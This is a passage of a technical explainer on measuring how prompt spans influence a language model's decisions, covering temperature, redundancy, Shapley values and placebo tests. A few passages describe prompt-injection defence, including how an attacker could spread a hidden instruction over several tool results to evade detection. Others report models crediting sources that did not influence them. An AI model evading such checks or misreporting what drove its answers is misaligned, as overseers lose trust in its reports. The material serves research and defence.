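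Lei and Liu also checked which tokens carried the signal. The correlation method passed 73.2% of the time with only the 10 most likely tokens, 82.3% with the whole vocabulary, and 82.4% with all but the 1,000 most likely tokens. So at least some of the changes among unlikely tokens are signal rather than noise.

This doesn't make SELD a good measure of influence on a decision. In its test, a score does well by recognising sentences that human annotators marked as evidence, whether or not those sentences affected what the model wrote. On another set of shortened contexts, used to test whether a score could detect the loss of a previously good answer, SELD did worse than the JSD at T = 1 (71.8–78.6% against 81.2–83.2%, by the same area measure). SELD is also of no use with only two options, because subtracting their average leaves only the scale and which option is ahead, so SELD becomes another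 top-choice test.

### Using T = 1

Papers usually use T = 1 and rarely discuss the choice. The formulas in Jiang and colleagues, *IHDec*, and Yang and colleagues have no temperature term, which is equivalent to setting T = 1. Lei and Liu call T = 1 the standard temperature and use it for the JSD in their main comparisons.

Setting T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, needs no tuning and allows comparison with published scores. However, this setting reflects the system's actual behaviour only if the system samples at T = 1, and it can hide a span's influence on a decision that is already nearly certain.

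### Using the deployment temperature

If the goal is to predict what a system will do, the natural choice is the temperature at which it runs. Suppose the shop runs its assistant at T = 0.3. The assistant then refuses about 0.1% of the time with the receipt and about 16% without it. At T = 1 the figures are 12% and 38%, which would give a misleading estimate of how many customers a missing receipt affects. At T = 0.3 the receipt's score is 0.080 bits, and the rule's is below 0.001 because removing the rule would hardly change what customers see. If the assistant always writes its most likely token, each score is either 0 or 1 bit.

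The advice to pool an option's spellings before applying T does not hold for the deployment temperature. A deployed system applies its temperature to each token before sampling, so to describe the system's behaviour, T must be applied to each token first and the spellings pooled afterwards.

Pooling an option's spellings before applying the temperature can change which option comes out more likely. Suppose "approve" has four spellings with a probability of 0.15 each, and "refuse" has one with 0.40. A system running at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so it refuses 64% of the time. Pooling first would give approval a probability of 69%. For an option that spans several tokens, the researcher likewise has to apply the temperature at each token and then multiply the probabilities. If the system also discards unlikely tokens before sampling, the calculation should discard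 them too.

### Using a calibrated temperature

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. To improve calibration, a researcher can use temperature scaling, which means choosing the single T that makes the model's probabilities best fit a set of decisions with known correct answers. Changing T affects the model's confidence but not its top choice, because the options stay in the same order.

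Suppose the shop audits past decisions and finds that the assistant was right 73% of the time when the margin was 2, and 95% of the time when it was 6. T = 2 fits both figures. At that temperature, removing the receipt lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.56. The rule scores 0.072 bits and the receipt 0.023, which reverses their ranking at T = 1.

A calibrated temperature suits questions about how much confidence a span justifies, which could matter if, for instance, the shop sends uncertain cases to a human. It reduces saturation when the model is overconfident, and it bases the choice of T on data instead of taste. However, fitting T requires labelled decisions, and the best T for one kind of decision may be wrong for another. A temperature fitted to ordinary prompts may also fail on prompts with a span missing, where the model's confidence may be less reliable. Calibration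 makes the score a better description of what the deployed system does only if the system applies the same temperature.

### Reporting a sweep

The remaining option is to compute the score at a range of temperatures, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and plot one curve per span. This takes almost no extra compute once the logits are saved. If one span's curve is above another's throughout, their ranking doesn't depend on T. If the curves cross, as they do in the refund example, the ranking at T = 1 is less reliable the closer the crossing point is to T = 1. The low-temperature end of the plot shows whether the top choice changes, and the high-temperature end shows how far the logits moved.

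A sweep also makes it tempting to pick the temperature that gives the most pleasing result. *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how unstable such a choice can be. Its method chooses among several actions proposed by a robot-control model, using the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without part of its input, such as the instruction. It applies a temperature only to the predictions made without that input, because these can be too concentrated on a few tokens to represent uncertainty well.

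With that temperature at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the robot succeeded on 43.9%, 44.3%, 43.8%, 48.1% and 45.5% of trials across 24 simulated kitchen tasks. T = 4 did best, but the success rates don't rise smoothly towards it, so some of its lead may be chance. Task success is also a different criterion from measuring influence, so this result doesn't support using T = 4 elsewhere.

Anyone who needs a single temperature should choose it on separate examples or before looking at the scores. For most decisions with listed options, the deployment temperature is best for the main score, with T = 1 reported beside it for comparison with other work. If the decision is nearly certain both with and without the span, the change in margin or a temperature sweep over those options can show whether the logits shifted a lot despite a low score.

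## How the rest of the context distorts a span's score

An influence score measures what a span adds to the rest of the prompt. If other text already supplies the same information, the span can score zero even though the model relies on that information. If the span has an effect only in combination with other text, its score includes their whole combined effect. The two cases below, both at a temperature of 1, show how misleading the scores can be.

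### Two copies of a rule, and a rule that needs a fact

Suppose the shop doesn't refund sale items, and a customer wants to return a kettle bought in a sale. The rule appears in both the system prompt and the policy document. With one or both copies present, the margin for "approve" is −3, so the assistant refuses about 95% of the time. With neither, the margin is 3, and it approves about 95% of the time.

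The rule appears in both the system prompt and the policy document, and the two copies are redundant. Deleting the copy in the system prompt leaves the margin at −3, so that copy scores 0. The copy in the policy document also scores 0. Deleting both copies reverses the decision and scores 0.72 bits. Someone who removes one span at a time would wrongly conclude that the rule had nothing to do with the refusal.

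Now suppose the rule appears only once, and only the order record shows that the kettle was on sale. The assistant refuses only when it has both. Removing the rule, the order record, or both moves the margin from −3 to 3 and scores 0.72 bits. The two spans' separate scores add up to 1.45 bits, twice the joint effect and more than the 1-bit maximum for any JSD. This is synergy, an effect that the spans have together but neither has alone.

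Both sets of scores correctly measure what happens when one span is missing. They are misleading only when read as each span's share of the responsibility.

Ordinary text contains both redundancy and synergy. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) examined 325 sets of two premises and a claim from essays, and estimated how much information the premises gave a language model about the claim. For Llama 3.2-3B, redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token and synergy averaged 0.32. When the premises came from different essays, redundancy was only 0.12. Two other models also showed positive synergy on average, and far more redundancy for real premise pairs than for mismatched ones.

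Leave-one-out scores can also understate contributions even without deliberate duplication. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams of AI agents that divided up a task. In one case, the reference contributions of three agents were 3, 11 and 0, but removing one agent at a time gave scores of 0, 8 and 0. Giving every agent an identical clone made the leave-one-out scores collapse, because the clone could always do the missing agent's work.

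Redundancy is a particular problem when the scores are used for security. *CausalArmor*, the defence that acts when an untrusted span outweighs the user's request, acknowledges that an attacker could spread malicious influence over several spans to weaken each one's signal. Removing one span at a time might miss a hidden instruction that is repeated in three tool results.

### Whether duplicates should score zero

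Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that repeating a sentence shouldn't make it look more important. They define a span's importance as the information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives, divided by the total for all spans. Under this definition, exact duplicates both score zero.

Suppose someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, person B repeats this, and person C suggests turning right. Sengupta and colleagues, who give this example, say that a good explanation should credit mainly A and give B almost nothing. But their formula gives neither A nor B credit for the left turn, because each repeats the other. Adding redundant text also reduces the score of the span it duplicates to zero, contrary to their claim that it leaves the scores of existing spans unchanged.

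Their definition suits someone who wants to know which text they could remove from a prompt without changing the answer. But an auditor who asks why the assistant refused the refund needs to find the rule, no matter how many times it appears in the prompt.

### Later text that repeats the span

The model's own writing can also duplicate a span. An earlier section described reasoning that restates the refund limit, so that deleting the limit from the prompt barely changes the decision. Agents often have this problem because their prompts fill up with their own notes, summaries and previous replies. If an agent reads an email at step 1 and writes "customer claims $350 for a faulty kettle" in its notes, deleting the email from the prompt at step 10 will have little effect, so the email will score close to zero and its influence will be attributed to the notes.

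*CausalArmor* measured a related effect of the agent's earlier reasoning. After the defence removed the hidden instructions from the prompt, attacks still succeeded 1.75% of the time if that reasoning stayed in place, compared with 0.29% if a placeholder replaced it.

The prompt's measured influence depends on where in the output it is measured. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared the average influence of the input with that of all the earlier text, including the model's own reasoning. In tests on maths, general knowledge and logic puzzles, the input's relative influence started high, generally fell as the reasoning went on, then rose again to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through. The researchers have not yet confirmed their explanation, which is that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached.

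The most direct remedy is to delete the span and the text after it, then let the model rewrite the later text, which measures the span's total effect. The model may still reproduce the removed content if it can work it out from other text, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence in the model's reasoning is.

Another option, which Jiang and colleagues describe, is to keep the reasoning fixed and measure how much deleting a prompt word changes the log-probability of the whole chain. If the model copied the refund limit into the second sentence of its reasoning, deleting the limit from the prompt changes that sentence's log-probability, even if it no longer affects the decision token.

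*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text. It estimates how much each generated token depends directly on every earlier token, multiplies these estimates along each route from the prompt to the answer, and adds the products. Suppose the refund limit has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.8 on a sentence in the reasoning, and that sentence has an influence of 0.9 on the answer. The limit's total influence is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Influences in a language model combine this way only approximately.

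How much of a span's influence passes through the reasoning depends on the span. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. The researchers concluded that a hint directly revealing the answer in the question's metadata encouraged models to justify that answer after the fact. With a subtler hint, the reasoning contributed to the decision.

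### Knowledge in the weights

A span can also score close to zero because the model learned the same thing in training and still has it in its weights after the span is deleted, as in the earlier example of *A Room of One's Own*.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of prior knowledge by training models further on some documents and holding back others. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages of context, three from the training documents and three from the held-back ones. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and compared each model's rankings before and after the extra training.

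The measure of agreement between the rankings before and after training runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models. For AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, it was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.47 on the three models. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the two rankings had little in common on the two smaller models. Some of the change may come from the training itself rather than from the specific facts the models learned.

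Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact. That is reasonable for a citation tool, but an influence score should fall once the model has learned the fact, because the model then depends less on the passage. The scores from ContextCite and AttriBoT did shift lower after training.

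A low influence score doesn't show why the score is low. Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess whether each passage contained knowledge from the extra training or new information. They used only questions that the model could answer without context after the training but not before. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A simple check is to run the model on the question with no supporting text. If it gives the same answer with about the same probability, its existing knowledge was probably enough, and a low score for a relevant document is unsurprising. The model may still have used the document when it was there. Zhou and colleagues note that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, so "non-influential" in their test means only that they measured no change.

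### The span's place in the prompt

A span's score also depends on its position in the prompt. The same sentence may affect the decision strongly just before the question and weakly in the middle of a long prompt. Sengupta and colleagues note that reordering retrieved passages can shift attribution scores even when the output stays the same. A ranking of ten documents by score therefore partly reflects their order in the prompt. This effect is separate from the shift in position that deleting a span causes for the text after it.

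If the order of the documents is arbitrary, as it often is with search results, the researcher can shuffle them several times and average each document's scores. Averaging assumes every order is equally plausible, which isn't true of a conversation or a chain of tool results. If a span scores high in only one order, the decision depends on how the program assembled the prompt.

### Removing spans in groups or pairs

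A researcher can detect redundancy by removing both copies. For a pair of spans, this takes four runs: the full context, the context without the first span, the context without the second, and the context without both. This table gives the results for the two kettle cases, in bits.

| Test | Rule stated twice | Rule and order record |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first span | 0 | 0.72 |
| Remove the second span | 0 | 0.72 |
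| Remove both | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Add either span alone | 0.72 | 0 |

Two spans are probably redundant if each scores low when removed alone but the pair scores high when removed together. If each span alone scores as high as the pair, each affects the decision only when the other is present.

The researcher should also look at the margins, because scores in bits don't add up even when the spans work independently. Suppose two unrelated complaints each lower the margin for "approve" by 3, so the margin is 3 with neither complaint, 0 with one and −3 with both. Starting from the full prompt, removing either complaint scores 0.21 bits and removing both scores 0.72. The effects on the margin add up exactly, but the pair's score is higher than the sum of the two individual scores, which could be mistaken for redundancy.

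Testing every pair takes many runs, since a prompt with 20 spans has 190 pairs, and removing two spans still leaves one copy of a rule that appears three times. It is usually better to group spans by content, such as every sentence that mentions the refund limit, but this works only if the researcher can recognise the overlapping spans. A group can also score zero because its members push the decision in opposite directions, as two sentences did in the earlier example of a customer's message.

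Removing spans in groups also helps when each span is too small to matter on its own. When Yang and colleagues removed single image tokens, the JSD for most patches was only between one in a million and one in 100,000, and they worried that differences this small might reflect computational error. A carrot in a picture covers many patches, so the others still show it when one is missing.

They instead used a weighted sum, in which the effect of a three-by-three square on the whole image counted 16 times as much as the central patch's effect within its square. Across 6,400 patches from 100 images, the combined score averaged around 0.004. This approach assumes that redundant patches are neighbours, so it would miss a second carrot on the other side of the picture. It also gives each central patch credit for an effect it shares with the eight patches around it.

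### Adding a span to an empty context

The reverse of leave-one-out starts with only the question, adds one span, and measures the divergence between the model's predictions with and without that span. With this method, each copy of the repeated rule scores 0.72 bits, because one copy is enough to produce a refusal. In the second case, the rule and the order record both score zero, because neither is enough alone.

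Removing a span tests whether it is necessary, adding it tests whether it is sufficient, and the two scores can differ greatly. Trinh and colleagues measured both as shares of the accuracy that the full context added. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that AttriBoT ranked first produced 56% of that gain when it was the only passage in the prompt. Removing it from the full context reduced the gain by only 7%, presumably because the other passages or the model's own knowledge could make up for its absence.

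Adding a span alone assumes that it makes sense in isolation, and that the model's response to a nearly empty prompt is informative about its response to the full one. Given a receipt but no policy, the assistant may ask a question instead of deciding. When Yang and colleagues gave three models a single image token and asked for a description, two of the models often refused to answer, so the researchers repeated the token 24 or 27 times to fill a line of an image. The test still revealed information that other measures had missed. For example, one model predicted "Carrot" with about 80% probability from patches that the usual attention-based measures rated as unimportant.

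### Averaging over random subsets

ContextCite tests each span against many different backgrounds instead of one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose random subsets of the context's sentences, with every subset equally likely. Each sentence then has an even chance of being kept.
2. For each subset, calculate the probability p of the model's original response.
3. Convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With two options and a single decision token, this is the margin for the answer the model gave.
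4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The regression is a LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. This lets it work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 subsets.

In the kettle cases, the response is "refuse", and its margin is either 3 or −3. Without the LASSO penalty, a span's weight is the average margin when it is present minus the average when it is absent. When the rule is repeated, the margin is always 3 with the first copy. Without that copy, it is 3 or −3 depending on the second copy and averages 0, so the first copy's weight is 3. In the other case, the margin averages 0 with the rule and −3 without it, so the rule's weight is also 3.

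The regression assigns duplicates the influence that leave-one-out scores miss. It doesn't distinguish the two cases, though its errors give a hint. For the repeated rule, it predicts margins of −1.5 with no copies, 1.5 with one and 4.5 with both, when the true values are −3, 3 and 3. Errors this large mean that the spans interact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the fit by predicting the effects of other random subsets and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

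The method assumes that only a few sentences matter and that their effects on the log-odds roughly add up. Good evidence supports both assumptions. With 32 subsets, the method usually matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. In the example with 98 sentences, two mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

Some of the evidence for sparsity is less convincing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. This leave-one-out test would miss sentences that duplicate one another.

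Random subsets also work badly when a prompt repeats the same information many times. If the prompt states the rule five times, a given copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 subset out of 16. Its weight falls from 3 to 0.375, and the LASSO may shrink it to zero. Each subset leaves out about half the context, so the scores describe prompts very different from the one that produced the answer.

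### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are spans, and v(S) is a number that measures what the model does when the prompt contains only the set of spans S. The Shapley value of span i among n spans is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that doesn't contain i

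A span's Shapley value is the change in v when that span is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the spans. For the kettle cases, let v(S) be the divergence between the model's predictions with S and with neither span. If the prompt states the rule twice, the first copy added contributes 0.72 bits and the second contributes 0. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.36 bits. With the rule and the order record, the first span added contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.72, so each again has a value of 0.36.

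Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, which corrects both the zeros in the first case and the double counting in the second. But they are the same in both cases, although removing one span would change nothing in the first and reverse the decision in the second. They are therefore useful for dividing credit among sources, but not for predicting what happens if the researcher deletes one.

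Calculating exact values requires evaluating every subset of the spans, and 20 spans have over a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method also assumes that the documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

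The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the resulting error. If v lies between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability the error from sampling M orders is at most √(2 ln(40n)/M) for all n spans. With 10 spans and 50 orders, the numbers the paper used for efficiency, the limit is 0.49. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case limit, but 50 orders may not be enough to separate spans with similar values.

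Chen and colleagues also compared Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, using the same model for v. They measured how often each method ranked a sentence that supports the answer above one that doesn't. Shapley values succeeded 78.4% of the time on the HotpotQA questions and leave-one-out 77.9%, while both scored 77.3% on a set of web search questions. In a test with five sentences hidden in a long text, Shapley values needed 500 sampled orders to match leave-one-out. But when they duplicated the supporting sentences for a question about a drug dose, leave-one-out greatly undervalued the duplicates, and its choice of sentences became close to random.

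These results suggest that leave-one-out is adequate when the supporting sentences say different things, as they usually do in such benchmarks. The evidence is indirect, because v came from a small network trained to recognise supporting sentences, not from a large language model. That network also ignores the order of the sentences. A large language model's answers may depend on the order, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the order of retrieved passages matters relatively little.

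*MaxShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values efficiently by assuming that each key point in an answer gets its value from the single best source for that point. This handles duplicate sources sensibly, but it can't represent a point that follows only from two sources together, such as the refusal of the kettle refund.

### Finding the interactions

An interaction score can separate the two kettle cases. For two spans, it is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). With the same v as before, this is 0.72 − 0.72 − 0.72 + 0 = −0.72 bits for the repeated rule, and 0.72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.72 bits for the rule and the order record. A negative score indicates redundancy, and a positive score indicates synergy. As with the pair test, the calculation is worth repeating with margins, because part of a score in bits can come from the scale.

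Interactions are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations of inputs. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier methods for interactions worked with only about 20 inputs, and extends the range to about 1,000. It runs the model with many different parts of the input hidden, then uses a sparse Fourier transform, which assumes that only a few interactions matter and can find them without testing every combination. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single score.

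SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces this number by fitting decision trees to the outputs from partly hidden inputs and extracting the interactions from them. It assumes that when several inputs interact, smaller groups of them also affect the output. The features it found influenced the output over 20% more than those chosen by methods that ignore interactions.

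The kettle cases fit this assumption because each span has an effect on average, but other cases don't. Suppose the assistant refuses refunds to customers whose accounts don't balance, and the prompt lists a $50 charge and a $50 payment. The assistant refuses if exactly one entry is missing and approves otherwise. Averaged over random subsets, neither entry has any effect, so ContextCite and Shapley values would both give each entry a score of zero. A method that relies on the hierarchy could also miss the pair, but leave-one-out would find both entries.

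### What a high or low score shows

A high score shows that the decision depended on the span in this prompt, but not that the span was enough to cause the decision or that it would matter beside different documents. A low score shows only that removing the span from this prompt changed little. The span may still be relevant, because other text may repeat its content, the model may already know it, or the decision may be so close to certain that the span's effect is hidden.

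This distortion matters most when someone uses the scores to shorten a prompt. If the shop removes every span that scores close to zero, it will delete both copies of the rule against refunding sale items, and the assistant will start approving those refunds. Removing one low-scoring span at a time and rescoring the rest avoids this, because once one copy is gone, the other scores 0.72 bits and stays in the prompt.

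## Testing a score against noise and against behaviour

Deleting any text from a prompt changes the model's probabilities at least slightly, so a score above zero doesn't show that a span mattered. To interpret a score of 0.01 bits, a researcher needs to compare it with the score for deleting irrelevant text of the same length.

### Where a score comes from when nothing of substance changed

Some of the score comes from the deletion itself, because removing a span shortens the prompt and moves later text. This effect is the same on every run, so averaging over repeated runs can't remove it.

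Rounding adds a smaller amount of noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order in which chips add numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce different logits on two runs.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much numerical nondeterminism changes the probability of the top token. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the average standard deviation for four models on competition maths problems was 0.003 to 0.006 at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. With FP16, which keeps more digits, the variation was below 0.001 in tests on two and four chips.

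For a single decision, rounding hardly matters. If it moves the probability of "approve" from 0.881 to 0.886, the score is about 0.00004 bits, over a thousand times less than the receipt's. Over a 500-token answer, though, that much noise at every token would add up to 0.02 bits. *DiFR* (2025) notes that on fixed hardware, software that gives the same result at any batch size removes much of the variation. The researcher can also measure the variation by running the full context several times in different batches and computing the divergence between runs. Comparing probabilities is better than comparing text here, because the probabilities can change without changing any token, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

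When answers are sampled, sampling is usually the largest source of noise. If the model reasons before it answers, or the interface returns only text, two sets of answers to the same prompt will differ by chance.

### Placebo spans

A placebo span is a piece of text that should not affect the decision. Removing it shows how large a score arises from removal alone. The procedure is:

1. Choose many placebos with about as many tokens as the span being tested, and in about the same part of the prompt.
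2. Remove them one at a time, with the same removal method, decision token and temperature as for the real span.
3. Collect their scores, which form the null distribution.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of placebos that score at least as high as the real span) / (1 + the number of placebos).
5. Treat the span as influential if p is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) uses the formula in step 4 for tests on a model's internal activity. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real span as a member of the null distribution, so p can never be zero. With 19 placebos, the lowest possible p is 0.05.

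If the prompt has little irrelevant text, the researcher can insert neutral paragraphs near the real span and score their removal. The researcher then has to score the real span in the same enlarged prompt.

Placebo spans of the same length as the real span can still differ from it in other ways. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own internal activity. It compared real changes with sham runs, in which nothing changed, and with random changes meant to disrupt the output as much as the real ones did. Ferrara points out that changes of the same size can do different amounts of damage. An influence score can't use the stricter control of matching the disruption, because it measures that disruption. A real span can therefore score higher than its placebos because removing it left a reference to something no longer in the prompt, so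 the researcher still has to read the remaining text.

Sometimes a placebo scores high because the model uses text that it should ignore. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) show a request for legal advice where the answer was sensitive to the person's name. That result is worth reporting in an audit, and the name shouldn't go into the null distribution.

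### Testing many spans

If a researcher tests ten irrelevant spans at p ≤ 0.05 and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values, comparing the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stopping at the first one that fails.

Suppose the refund prompt has ten spans and the researcher removes 199 placebos. These are the three highest-scoring spans, with invented placebo counts:

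| Span | Score (bits) | Placebos scoring at least as high | p | Holm's limit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 0.067 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| Company rule | 0.055 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| Customer's greeting | 0.014 | 7 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | No |

The greeting would have passed an uncorrected test. With only 99 placebos, nothing could pass, because the lowest possible p would be 0.01.

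*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 99 null trials and Holm's method to test which attention heads carry evidence. It also computes a confidence interval for the true rate at which null trials would match the real result. If none of the 99 trials do, the 95% interval still extends to 3.7%, so a p-value of 0.01 is less precise than it looks.

Each of its null trials repeats the whole selection procedure, including the choice of a shortlist of 192 heads. The same approach works when a researcher reports only the top-scoring span. The highest of ten scores is likely to be large even if none of the spans matters, so the fair comparison is with the highest of ten placebo scores, over many repeated draws of ten.

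Pooling placebos from many prompts saves computation but can give the wrong threshold for a particular prompt. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026), which checks a different kind of span score, used a separate null for each setting, with 2,000 permutations each. On HotpotQA, every span it tested exceeded its null, including some with a measured gap of only 0.009. With enough placebos, even a trivial influence can become statistically significant, so the score and the two probabilities still matter.

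### Why a fixed cut-off doesn't transfer

Li and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they describe as roughly the median noise, the system reports that the model used no passage. This is better than always naming the top sentence, because some sentence will score highest even when the model answers from memory.

The choice of 0.02 is hard to justify. If it is the median score for irrelevant sentences, half of them score higher. Assuming their scores are independent, the chance that five irrelevant sentences all score below 0.02 is only about 3%, and for 94 sentences, the average for MuSiQue, it is practically zero. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for a Swedish singer's date of birth. A sentence praising his songwriting scores 0.02, and one about his solo career scores 0.03.

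Summed scores also grow with the length of the answer. A 10-token answer reaches the 0.02-bit cut-off with an average of 0.002 bits per token, while a 200-token answer needs only 0.0001. The cut-off doesn't carry over between temperatures either, as the receipt's scores showed, or between models. A model that is nearly certain of each word will give low scores even when it relies on a passage, and a model that runs in a less precise number format will have more noise.

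Trinh and colleagues apply a relative cut-off to leave-one-out scores. They set negative log-probability drops to zero, divide each remaining drop by the total, and count a passage as used if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. This cut-off adapts to the scale of the scores. But because the shares add up to one, at least one passage counts as used whenever any drop is positive, even if all the drops are negligible.

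Placebos avoid these problems because their scores come from the same model, temperature and answer as the real ones. If no span scores higher than its placebos, the system can report that it found no influential passage. However, two passages that repeat the same fact could still have been decisive together.

### A study of 111 spans

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) shows how much of an apparent effect can be noise. To find which parts of an assistant's earlier messages harm its later answers, the researchers picked 111 spans of the assistant's prose and code from 30 conversations in Lost in Conversation, a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a task bit by bit. They reran the final turn many times with and without each span, keeping everything else identical, for a total of 3,357 assistant turns.

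The outcome measure was accuracy, not JSD. An effect of +0.25 means that removing the span raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so some difference would appear by chance even if the span did nothing.

The effects had a standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.125 under a null with the same number of reruns (p = 0.0085). Sixteen spans changed accuracy by at least 0.25 in either direction, versus 9.3 expected under the null (p = 0.017). The average effect was only +0.020. The researchers conclude that a minority of spans cause the harm.

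That conclusion is reasonable for the group, but it doesn't identify which spans have real effects. Chance alone could account for more than half of the 16 large effects. If noise and real effects are independent, subtracting the null variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the real effects, which is smaller than that of the noise.

Three controls came out as expected. Removing a span with no content raised accuracy by 0.033, which was not statistically significant. Removing a planted false statement raised it by 0.368, and removing a span with the full task and the correct database query lowered it by 0.447.

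These figures don't carry over directly to influence scores. Reading the probabilities at a decision token avoids sampling noise, so much smaller effects can be detectable. Accuracy also misses some changes that the JSD would reflect, such as a switch from one wrong answer to another.

### Whether the original answer becomes less likely

A common check is to remove the top-ranked spans and see whether the original answer becomes less likely. Li and colleagues' top sentence passes, but the check adds little for a single span because the JSD and the fall in probability come from the same two runs. It is more useful when the ranking comes from a method that needs less compute, or when several top spans are removed at once.

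The comparison should be with randomly chosen spans. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with attention heads inside the model. Disabling the ten heads with the highest scores gave an average JSD of 2.23, and disabling ten random heads gave 1.53, about two-thirds as much.

A fall in probability is also the wrong test when spans shift the decision in opposite directions. In the refund example, removing the receipt makes "approve" less likely, but removing the rule makes it more likely. If their effects on the margin are additive, removing both raises the probability of "approve" from 0.88 to 0.99, so the two most influential spans would fail the check even though their scores are correct. The researcher should either rank spans by a signed measure first or test for a change in either direction.

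### Whether sampled answers change

The test by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, defines influence by the model's answers. A piece of information counts as influential if the model gives the answer it supports when the information is present, and gives that answer at most once in four tries when the information is absent. Information that changes the answer to something else, for instance by prompting the model to correct a false claim, counts as non-influential.

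This definition is easy to understand and needs no probabilities, but four tries is a small sample. Suppose a model gives a certain answer one time in three whether or not a user suggests it, so the suggestion has no effect. About 20% of the time, the model will still give that answer with the suggestion and at most once in four tries without it, and the rule will wrongly label the suggestion influential. This error is rare when the model almost always or almost never gives the answer without the suggestion.

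Despite this noise, the labels contain information. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer depended on the information supplied, using these labels as the correct responses. Training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, and guessing gives 0.50. When they shuffled the labels among the examples before training, the model stayed at chance.

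The labels also show that a model can often credit a source that did not influence its decision. GPT-5 mini credited the user's suggestion in 71% of cases where it was influential and 65% of cases where it was not. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 55% and 23%.

### Whether a planted span is found

Nobody knows the true influence of each span in an ordinary prompt, so researchers can test a score by planting a span that they know should matter. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hid a sentence giving the password to an invented place, "the zone of Hagazin", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, the paper measured each method's hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question, the only parts that should matter.

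The tests on Llama-2-7B covered seven methods, including gradient-based methods, Shapley values and the attention-based method by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry. Even with the shortest texts, irrelevant tokens received over half of the score. Above about 1,000 tokens the hit ratios dropped steeply, and above 2,000 several methods did little better than giving every token the same score. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, the irrelevant text received over 90% of the score.

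None of the seven methods is leave-one-span-out, and the hit ratio can understate how well such a score picks out the planted sentence. Suppose the planted sentence scores 1 bit and 200 irrelevant sentences score 0.005 bits each. The hit ratio is 50%, although the planted sentence scores 200 times as high as any other. For a leave-one-out score, it makes more sense to report how often the planted span ranks first and how far its score exceeds those of the placebos. Subtracting the median placebo score from every span's score before computing the hit ratio would also help.

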